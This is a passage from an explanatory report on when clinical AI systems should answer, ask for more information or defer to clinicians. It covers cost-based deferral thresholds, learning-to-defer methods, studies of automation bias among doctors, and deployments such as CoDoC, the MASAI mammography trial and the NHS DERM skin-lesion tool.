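| Received the full set of recommended early care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The researchers estimated that 22 more patients survived than would have done without the system. The improvement in early care offers a plausible explanation.

Deaths fell by only 0.8 percentage points between the two periods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported reduction of 1.9 points depends on a statistical forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. The forecast allowed for seasonal changes and differences between patients, but there was no comparison hospital without COMPOSER over the same months, so other changes in care could have contributed. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

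The alerts might also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. If they led doctors to test and treat milder cases, the death rate among recorded sepsis patients would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The study included about 7.2 sepsis patients per day before the alerts and 7.9 per day afterwards. However, patients were about equally ill at the onset of sepsis in both periods, and the increase could be because the later period fell mostly in winter, when infections are more common.

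Boussina and colleagues did not measure COMPOSER's effects on patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They also did not compare it with a version that never answers "indeterminate", so their results support the whole alert system, not this feature in particular. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat a patient with an indeterminate result differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest telling staff why the result was indeterminate, so that they could, for example, order any missing blood tests.

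## Setting rules for answering, asking or deferring

Even with a good uncertainty signal, a hospital has to decide how uncertain the model can be before it should ask for more information or defer to a clinician. This threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, what a clinician's time costs, and whether one more fact would settle the question. The calculations below assume that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, including for the rarer conditions.

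### Deriving the deferral range from costs

Suppose that leaving a serious disease untreated costs 100, treating a patient who does not have it costs 5, and passing the patient to a clinician costs 3. The last figure covers both the clinician's time and the clinician's occasional mistakes. The units are arbitrary, because only the ratios matter. If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

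- leave untreated: 100 × p
- treat: 5 × (1 − p)
- defer: 3

| Probability of disease | Leave untreated | Treat | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 3 | Leave untreated |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 3 | Defer |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 3 | Defer |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 3 | Treat |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 3 | Treat |

Deferring has a lower expected loss than leaving the patient untreated when p is above 3%, and a lower expected loss than treating when p is below 40%. The system should therefore defer between 3% and 40%. At 50%, the patient is as likely to have the disease as not, but treatment is still the best choice because it does so little harm compared with a missed case.

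The two limits follow from the costs:

lower limit = cost of deferring / cost of a missed disease

upper limit = 1 − cost of deferring / cost of needless treatment

Without a clinician to defer to, the system would treat everyone whose probability is above 4.8%, where treating and not treating have the same expected loss. That loss is also 4.8, and the better option has a lower expected loss at every other probability, so deferring would never be worthwhile if its expected loss were above 4.8.

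The same method works for longer lists of conditions and treatments. For each possible action, the system multiplies the probability of each condition by the harm that would result from the action if the patient had that condition, then adds up the results. It chooses the action with the lowest total.

#### Chow's rule

The calculation is simpler when every error carries the same penalty. If that penalty is 1 and the penalty for deferring is c, the system should answer only when its most likely diagnosis has a probability of at least 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so a system choosing between two diagnoses would defer when the probability of each is between 20% and 80%.

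*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces this approach to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Any system with a single confidence threshold, such as "defer below 80%", uses Chow's rule and so treats all errors as equally bad, even if its developers didn't intend that. With the costs in the earlier example, that threshold would be dangerous. If a patient has a 15% probability of disease, the model is 85% sure that the disease is absent, so the patient would go home untreated. The expected cost of that decision is 15, compared with 3 for deferring.

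#### How the range moves when the costs change

| Change to the example | Deferral range |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 40% |
| Deferring costs 1 | 1% to 80% |
| Deferring costs 4 | 4% to 20% |
| Deferring costs 5 | Never defer |
| A missed disease costs 1,000 | 0.3% to 40% |
| Needless treatment costs 20 | 3% to 85% |

A higher penalty for missing a disease lowers only the lower limit, while a higher penalty for needless treatment, for example because the drug can cause serious bleeding, raises only the upper limit. The upper limit is also more sensitive to changes in this example. If the penalty for needless treatment were 4 instead of 5, the upper limit would fall from 40% to 25%. A team should therefore recalculate the range with each penalty somewhat higher and lower, and count how many patients would change category.

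The weights given to these outcomes are partly value judgements, so a developer should not set them alone. Clinicians and patients should compare a missed disease with needless treatment. A developer can ask them how many people they would treat needlessly to avoid missing one case. An answer of 20 gives the ratio of 100 to 5 used here. Managers know better what other work an hour of a specialist's time would displace. Patients also differ, as the two men with prostate cancer did, so the agreed weights should be a default that a clinician can change for a particular patient.

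### When a question is worth asking

The system can also ask a question instead of answering or deferring. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% probability of the disease, and asking carries a penalty of 0.3 per patient. The reply separates the conditions with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Answer | With disease | Without disease | New probability | Best action | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
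| Positive | 180 | 80 | 69% | Treat | 80 × 5 = 400 |
| Negative | 20 | 720 | 2.7% | Leave untreated | 20 × 100 = 2,000 |

Adding 300 for the questions brings the total loss to 2,700, or 2.7 per patient. The loss per patient would be 3 for deferring, 4 for treating everyone and 20 for doing nothing, so asking is the best option. If questions were free, the loss from asking would be 2.4 per patient, which is 0.6 less than for deferring, so asking remains the best option unless each question adds more than 0.6.

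With this question available, asking first has the lowest expected loss for any patient whose probability is between about 0.7% and 71%. That covers the whole deferral range and extends well beyond it on both sides. Some of these patients will still need a clinician, because their probability will be between 3% and 40% after they answer.

A less accurate question might be useless. With 70% sensitivity and specificity, a positive answer would raise the probability from 20% to 37%, and a negative one would lower it to 10%. The system would defer in both cases, so asking the question would not change its decision.

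Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, prove a general version of this rule, in which a fact is worth obtaining when it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for obtaining it. They add that the reduction depends on who will use the fact. A scan may help a specialist a great deal but a general doctor very little, so a system that chooses both the clinician and the test should choose them together. The penalty for a test should also account for delay. Asking the patient a question takes seconds, but a blood test may take an hour, which is too long for a very sick patient to wait.

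#### Language models often ask badly

The calculation assumes that the system can choose the right question and stop at the right time. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by turning medical exam questions into interviews. The model received the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn it could either answer the exam question or request another fact, which a second program looked up in the patient's record.

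The models always answered with the information they had unless the instructions said they could ask questions. Telling them they could ask lowered accuracy by 11.3% compared with having them answer immediately from the same few facts.

Li and colleagues identify deciding when to ask as a key difficulty. They had the models explain their reasoning and rate their own confidence before each turn, and in some versions averaged several ratings. The best method improved accuracy by 22.3%, but accuracy was still 10.3% lower than when the models had all the facts at the start. Removing irrelevant parts of the conversation also helped. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so current ones may well ask better, but the approach remains useful because it separates the parts of the task. *ALFA* (2025), for example, used the same interviews to compare ways of writing questions, without changing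 the parts that decide when to stop and what to answer.

#### Three models choose between deciding, asking and deferring

More recent models also differ widely in how they handle incomplete cases. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic patients, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the facts about each patient. In each of the 200 resulting states, the model had to give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician, without knowing how many facts remained.

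At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had three-quarters of the facts. GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini. Qwen 3.8 asked for more information most often of the three, including in half of the cases where it already had all the facts.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from the instructions, which required the models to decide whether the evidence was "sufficient" but didn't specify how bad each kind of mistake would be. Each model therefore applied its own standard. A hospital can avoid this by having the model report probabilities and choosing the action with a fixed rule that uses agreed weights for each kind of mistake.

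Yang and Wu also tested how good Qwen's questions were. In the 105 states where it asked a question and a fact was available, they compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random.

| After the new fact | Fact chosen by Qwen | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave the correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

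The model seemed more likely to decide when it chose its own fact, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Its accuracy did not reliably improve. This combination is bad for a live system, because each question means that fewer patients see a clinician, while the remaining diagnoses are no safer.

The researchers then gave Qwen the same states with only two options, to answer or to abstain. The published percentages imply the following counts.

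| Outcome | Answer or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

Adding the option to ask for a further fact led to 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. Some of the loss is an artefact of the test, because Qwen asked for a further fact in 25 states where none was left, and the test counted these requests as giving no diagnosis. The study also allowed only one question per case, ran GPT without its reasoning mode, and had no experts judge which action was right in each state. Still, it shows that giving a system the option to ask can make it worse, so a team should compare the system with and without that option.

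### When to commit during a conversation

In an ambulance, the software may have no chance to ask questions. It monitors the crew's conversation with the patient and has to choose when to suggest a diagnosis. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small language model to do this.

Each recorded conversation in the training data comes with a final diagnosis, but nobody has marked when that diagnosis became clear. Training the model to give the final diagnosis from the first sentence would teach it to guess. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated that moment with another model, which tried to diagnose the patient eight times at each step. They chose the earliest step from which at least six of the eight attempts were right for the rest of the conversation. They ignored the opening exchanges, where almost any diagnosis is still possible. The system learned to defer before the chosen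 step and to give the diagnosis after it.

A second round of training gave the system 1 point for a correct first diagnosis, and took away 4.5 points for a wrong one and 1.5 for never giving one. As before, these values imply a threshold. Taken alone, they make giving a diagnosis better than never giving one if it is more than about 55% likely to be right. Further rewards favoured early diagnoses and discouraged the system from changing a correct one later.

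On 60 simulated emergency calls, the system gave its first diagnosis about 22% of the way through and was right 76.7% of the time. Two much larger models without special training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, were right 82.8% and 75.0% of the time. On a second dataset, made up of ordinary medical interviews, all three were right only about half the time.

One clinician, trained as an emergency medical technician, read the same 60 calls step by step.

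| | System | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Correct 30% of the way through | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| Correct at the end | 80.0% | 90.0% |

The figures for the system come from a single training run, so they differ slightly from the average above. The system did better early on and the clinician did better at the end, which suggests using it for early suggestions that the crew can drop as they learn more. But when the clinician reviewed the system's suggestions with the correct diagnosis in view, 35 of the 60 sequences seemed helpful, 5 neutral and 20 harmful. Wrong diagnoses were the most common complaint, followed by poor timing. One clinician's opinion is weak evidence. The system also had only the words, so it missed things the crew often notices without mentioning, such as the patient's skin colour or a monitor reading.

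### Learning to defer

The calculations so far gave deferring a fixed penalty of 3, but clinicians are better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training a system to account for this in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an approach called learning to defer. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so a fixed confidence threshold would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should handle them itself, despite its uncertainty.

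The objective is to minimise the loss of the whole system:

average loss = average over cases of (the model's loss if it answers, or the clinician's loss if it defers)

If all errors are equally bad and the clinician's time is free, the best rule is to defer when:

P(clinician is right | inputs) ≥ P(most likely diagnosis | inputs)

The table compares this with a rule of deferring whenever the model's confidence is below 80%, using four invented groups of 100 patients each.

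| Group | Model right | Clinician right | 80% threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 60% | 50% | Defer | Keep |
| Easy, but easier for the clinician | 90% | 97% | Keep | Defer |
| Easy for both | 95% | 92% | Keep | Keep |
| Hard for the model only | 55% | 85% | Defer | Defer |
| Total errors | 100 | 76 | 80 | 63 |

Both rules send 200 patients to the clinician. The threshold leads to 80 errors, slightly more than if the clinician had seen everybody, while learning to defer leads to 63. If the rule also accounts for the clinician's time, the system should defer only when the clinician's advantage is larger than the value placed on that time. Madras and colleagues also prove that if clinicians do equally well on every case, learning to defer gives the same result as a fixed penalty for deferring, so Chow's rule is a special case.

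#### Training such a system

The training data need three things for each case: the inputs, the true diagnosis and the clinician's own answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to use them to train the diagnosis and the deferral together. They give an ordinary classifier one extra output, "defer", and minimise this quantity for each case:

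loss = −log(probability of the true diagnosis) − [1 if the clinician was right, otherwise 0] × log(probability of "defer")

The network can reduce its loss by learning the diagnosis or by learning to defer, but deferring reduces the loss only when the clinician was right. The option to defer matters most for a small model or a small data set, because it lets the network concentrate on the cases that clinicians get wrong.

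With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimising this loss leads to the best possible rule. But Mao reports a later proof that, with restricted models, training on this loss may fail to find a combination of model and deferral rule that makes no errors, even when one exists.

Neither paper includes evidence from real clinics. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used artificial experts for their chest X-rays. Suitable records are scarce because hospitals rarely store a clinician's independent answer with a confirmed diagnosis.

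#### When the clinicians change

A system trained this way has learned when to defer from the strengths of particular clinicians. Suppose it defers the second group in the table because experienced clinicians diagnose 97% of those patients correctly. At night, junior doctors who are right 85% of the time take over. They make 15 errors in the 100 deferred patients, where the experienced clinicians would have made 3 and the model 10. The deferral rule can also become outdated after a training course, a change of guideline or the arrival of a new scanner.

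Madras and colleagues suggest collecting answers from many clinicians, since people often make similar mistakes. The hospital can also keep separate estimates for day and night staff, and repeat the measurement when the team changes. The danger is greater if the recorded answers are biased. When clinicians have been less accurate for one group of patients, the system will rightly defer fewer of those patients to them, but only if the reference diagnoses don't share that bias.

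### CoDoC

Google's CoDoC, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, applies the idea to products that a hospital cannot retrain. Its developers report that it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed result for each past case, and never uses the image (*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023).

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, preprint) describes how CoDoC finds the range of AI scores at which to defer to a clinician. At each score, CoDoC estimates how much more often the clinician was right than the AI. A setting gives more weight to either missed disease or false positives. CoDoC defers wherever the clinician has the advantage, usually for scores in the middle. With few cases, many different ranges fit the past data equally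 well, so CoDoC smooths the estimates before comparing them.

In British breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table gives the results for a test set of 25,856 women.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

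Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading, although the specificities in the table put the reduction closer to 20%. Either way, the combination did at least as well as the radiologists with a third of their work. CoDoC also deferred more women over 70, for whom the AI was less accurate, although it had no data on age.

The researchers applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from three screening centres in Dhaka. Specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems, with similar sensitivity, but the two best systems did not improve. To find out why, the researchers fitted CoDoC's rule to the test answers, which a fair evaluation would not allow, and still gained almost nothing. These two systems were so much better than the radiologists that the radiologists did not do better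 in any range of scores. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

CoDoC worked fairly well with new clinicians, improving sensitivity, specificity or both for every British radiologist whose readings it had not been trained on. In a US hospital where the AI had become less accurate, the researchers refitted the deferral rule with local cases, and the AI and radiologists together again did better than either alone.

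All of these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical", and no patient's care depended on it. The radiologists had read a normal mix of mammograms, without knowing that software would later defer some of them. In a live service they would see a harder mix with more cancers, and they might read them differently.

The approach can also work when doctors and AI are better at recognising different stages of the same disease. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring of the liver, while the model was better at detecting early scarring. Choosing between them reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

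### When clinicians are short of time

A deferral range can contain more patients than the clinicians can see. The obvious response is to send them the most uncertain cases, but the patients who would benefit most are those for whom deferring saves the most. With the original costs:

| Probability of disease | Cheapest option without a clinician | Saving from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Leave untreated, 3.5 | 0.5 |
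| 5% | Treat, 4.75 | 1.75 |
| 20% | Treat, 4 | 1 |
| 35% | Treat, 3.25 | 0.25 |

The patient at 5% should come first. A simple way to apply this is to raise the penalty for deferring until the available staff can see every deferred patient. At a penalty of 4, the deferral range shrinks from 3–40% to 4–20%, and the patients no longer deferred are those who would have gained least from it. CoDoC has a similar setting that penalises deferral.

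Suppose waiting for a clinician also adds 10 units of harm if the patient has the disease. The expected harm of deferring is then 3 + 10p, where p is the probability of disease, and the upper limit for deferring falls from 40% to about 13%. Above that limit, the system should recommend treatment straight away, and a clinician can review it later.

Better deferral rules can also save doctors time. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. For fluid around the lungs, their system deferred 36% of patients to doctors, compared with 69% for the ordinary method, or 330 fewer in every 1,000. Both methods reached an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive reports that are right.

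### Danger signs that override the probability

Some patients should see a clinician regardless of the model's estimate. For a breathless patient, the reasons for this might include blue lips, new confusion, fainting, coughing up blood or a very low oxygen level.

Such rules are necessary because the penalty calculation can depend on probabilities too small for any hospital to check easily. If missing a pulmonary embolism carries a penalty of 1,000, the system should defer anyone whose probability of having one is above 0.3%. Among 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 0.3%, about three should have an embolism, but even if exactly three do, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%. A model with no label for embolism gives no estimate, so the system may never defer a patient who has one.

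Yang and Wu likewise conclude that a live system would need explicit criteria for escalating a case. Clinicians should write them, and ordinary software should check them before it runs the model, so that a high confidence score cannot override them. The list has to be short. If a sign occurs in 100 of every 1,000 patients, all 100 go to a clinician, and if most of them are well, they take up time that others in the deferral range needed. The team can use past records to count how many patients would be referred for each sign and how many of them had a dangerous condition.

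The software can apply these rules only to facts that someone has entered. If nobody records that a patient has blue lips, it cannot act on them, so staff need a way to send any patient to a clinician without relying on the software. The software should also reapply the rules whenever someone enters a new fact, because a patient who was talking normally on arrival may be confused an hour later.

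## Handing over uncertain cases and auditing the rest

A deferral rule selects the patients a clinician should see, but it helps those patients only if the clinician then decides well. Most simulations of deferral, including the CoDoC results, reuse clinicians' past answers and assume that reading "the model defers to you" would not have changed them.

### What clinicians do when the model defers

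*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, adapted from real patients, and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. Each case included the patient's history, medicines, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

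The clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw a model's scores for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except where the researchers had replaced a misleading one with "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
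|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (needless treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores removed the extra false positives but not the extra false negatives. At these rates, clinicians would fail to treat 31 of every 100 patients who need a particular treatment if they had no AI, and 42 if the model deferred. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating needlessly. A hospital that uses clinicians' old records to estimate the harm of deferring may therefore underestimate it.

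The clinicians answered an online survey, and they might decide differently with a real patient. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, whereas a live system, without those diagnoses, would let more wrong scores through. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, although the rise in false negatives was. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness later in the survey could account for some of the missed treatments.

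Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a deferral was not evidence for or against it. Clinicians may also have given more weight to the conditions with visible scores because those conditions came to mind more easily. If so, hiding all three scores whenever the model defers on one might help, but the researchers did not test this.

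Experience with such software may limit the rise in missed cases after a deferral. The false negative rate after a deferral was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such software, and 2 points higher among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

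Deferring can also change how people treat the advice they still receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI adviser for a series of personal finance decisions. For some participants, the adviser gave no advice on a random selection of decisions. Among these participants, those who considered themselves experts accepted more of the remaining advice, while those who did not tended to accept less. The quality of the advice was the same with and without the abstentions, so it cannot explain the difference. If clinicians react similarly, frequent deferrals could make senior doctors more receptive to the remaining advice and junior doctors less so, but an online finance experiment is weak evidence about hospitals.

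### Automation bias

The fall to 50% among clinicians who saw the wrong scores is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Training does not reliably prevent it. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output.

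The researchers gave half of the doctors advice with planted errors on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors who received the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer exam-style questions on their own. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with this advice. The table shows what happened when only the physician or only the model was right at first.

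| Physician's view of the sources | Accepted the model's right answer | Kept own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the model | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported the model | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one about two-thirds of the time. There were few such cases, and physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, a link to a source offers little protection if a busy reader can wrongly assume that the source supports the answer.

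Estimates of how often automation bias occurs vary, partly because researchers divide by different totals. It was rare in the nephrology trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that wrong AI output led pathologists into error in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so it misled pathologists in 10% of the readings where it was wrong.

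*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a less favourable balance of benefit and harm from AI advice among pathology experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI, wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements, while right advice corrected 29 wrong ones. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but when the bias occurred under time pressure, the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

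Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A commercial system with that error rate might lose its users' trust fairly quickly.

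One remedy is to show how reliable each piece of advice is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the system's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green signal generated by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal cannot help when the other models make the same mistake.

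### Designing the handover

When the software hands over a case, it can show the clinician no advice, a list of possible conditions, the reason for the deferral, or advice only after the clinician has recorded a view. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an alternative to deferral called selective disclosure, in which the clinician decides every case and the software controls only whether its advice is shown.

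#### Showing no advice

The results from Chanda and colleagues give a rough way to decide whether advice is worth showing. Overall, physicians accepted correct advice in 64% of the cases they had got wrong, and gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases the model got wrong. The table applies these rates to 100 cases in which only the physician or only the model is right.

| Model right | Physician right | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Net effect |
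|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 45 | 11 | +34 |
| 50 | 50 | 32 | 18 | +14 |
| 30 | 70 | 19 | 25 | −6 |

Hiding the advice is better only if the model is right in fewer than about 36 of these 100 cases. That can happen among deferred cases, because the deferral rule selects those where the model is weak. But the calculation assumes that hiding the advice does not change the clinician's judgement, and the results from Jabbour and colleagues suggest that it does.

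#### A list without a ranking

Listing COPD, heart failure and pneumonia in alphabetical order would remind the clinician of each condition without favouring one. The closest evidence comes from a ranked list. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

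| Format | Accuracy compared with no advice | Agreement with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the ranked list were the most likely to give the same wrong diagnosis as the model's first choice. That is surprising, since the other four suggestions should have encouraged them to consider alternatives. However, the model's first choice was right in 65% of cases with the list, while its diagnosis was right in 80% with the reasoning. The advantage of the reasoning disappeared when the researchers analysed only the cases where the three formats were equally right or wrong. Removing the ranking might make radiologists less likely to follow the first suggestion, but the study did not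 test an unranked list.

#### Naming the reason and the missing fact

For the breathless 70-year-old with COPD, a message could read: "No estimate for heart failure, because there is no BNP result. This is not evidence against heart failure." This wording would show the clinician which test to order and address the misreading that Jabbour and colleagues suspect. The order form could also require a decision on each deferred condition, so nobody skips one by accident. None of these trials tested either idea, so a hospital should test the exact wording on its own staff before launch.

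A longer handover note may make little difference to what clinicians do. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The researchers could not tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used it, and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The specialists evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text, which is reassuring about automation bias.

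#### Recording the clinician's view first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for 70 US doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors consulted the AI from the start, while others recorded their own answers first. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, a difference that was not significant. Both scores were higher than the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources.

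On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who started with the AI scored 9 points higher. Recording a view before seeing the AI's has therefore not been shown to improve accuracy, and it did not stop the dermatology physicians from abandoning correct answers. Its main benefit is that it gives the hospital an independent judgement, which the hospital needs to find out what clinicians add and to train a deferral rule.

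Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's supposedly independent opinion tended to follow the doctor's. The AI was told to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but it received both at the same time. Developers can avoid this by running the AI on the case before giving it the doctor's answer.

A deferred case needs a named recipient, a time limit and a backup contact if the recipient does not respond. Yang and Wu warn that inappropriate deferrals could delay care or add to clinicians' workload. They counted a deferral as no decision rather than a correct one, because nobody had established which of their cases a clinician ought to see. Similarly, a hospital should count a deferred case as a success only once the patient has received the right care.

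### Mammography: one radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested an alternative to the usual double reading of mammograms in 105,934 women. A commercial AI system scored each mammogram in the intervention group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

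The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
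| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the new arrangement also cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers at screening. The reduction in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That result narrowly met the trial's target of ruling out a 20% increase. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

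MASAI is strong evidence for using AI to decide how much attention each scan receives. It provides little evidence about letting software decide alone, because every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist. Coverage, the share of cases the software decides without a human, was therefore zero. The trial also combined the risk scores with the marks on the images, so it cannot separate their effects.

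### Skin lesions in the NHS: letting software discharge patients

DERM, made by Skin Analytics, decides some cases alone. It assesses skin lesions in adults whom a GP has referred for suspected cancer. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM assigns it to one of a fixed list of types. NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS in England, says that if a lesion has features of several types, DERM reports the most serious.

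If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, these patients receive their results with advice to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes. If DERM reports cancer or a pre-cancerous condition, an NHS dermatologist reviews the images and decides what to do.

#### Who is excluded

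About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM, according to company data in NICE's committee discussion. They include lesions under hair, under or around nails, on mucous membranes such as the lips, and on the palms or soles. Dermatologists can assess many of these from photographs, but patients with lesions on the palms or soles usually go straight to a dermatologist. Services still use face-to-face appointments for people with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer.

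A clinician must review DERM's result for patients with black or brown skin. The available data do not show that DERM is less accurate for these patients, but include few cases from them. In two of the main studies, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says the company's platform can automatically send patients with black or brown skin to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them, which affects about 2–4% of all patients.

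#### What happens to 1,000 referrals

In the company's data from NHS services, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma. In its draft guidance, NICE noted that the melanoma figure would mean wrongly discharging one melanoma patient in 20. Estimates of specificity range from 42% to 73%. The table uses the lowest estimate and NICE's figure that 6% of referred patients have cancer, on the assumption that this rate is the same for eligible and ineligible patients.

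| DERM's result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Discharged from the urgent pathway | 1 | 296 |
| Sent to a dermatologist | 44 | 409 |
| Not eligible for DERM | 15 | 235 |

The software would discharge about 30% of patients, which matches NHS England's estimate. Roughly one in 220 of those discharged would have cancer.

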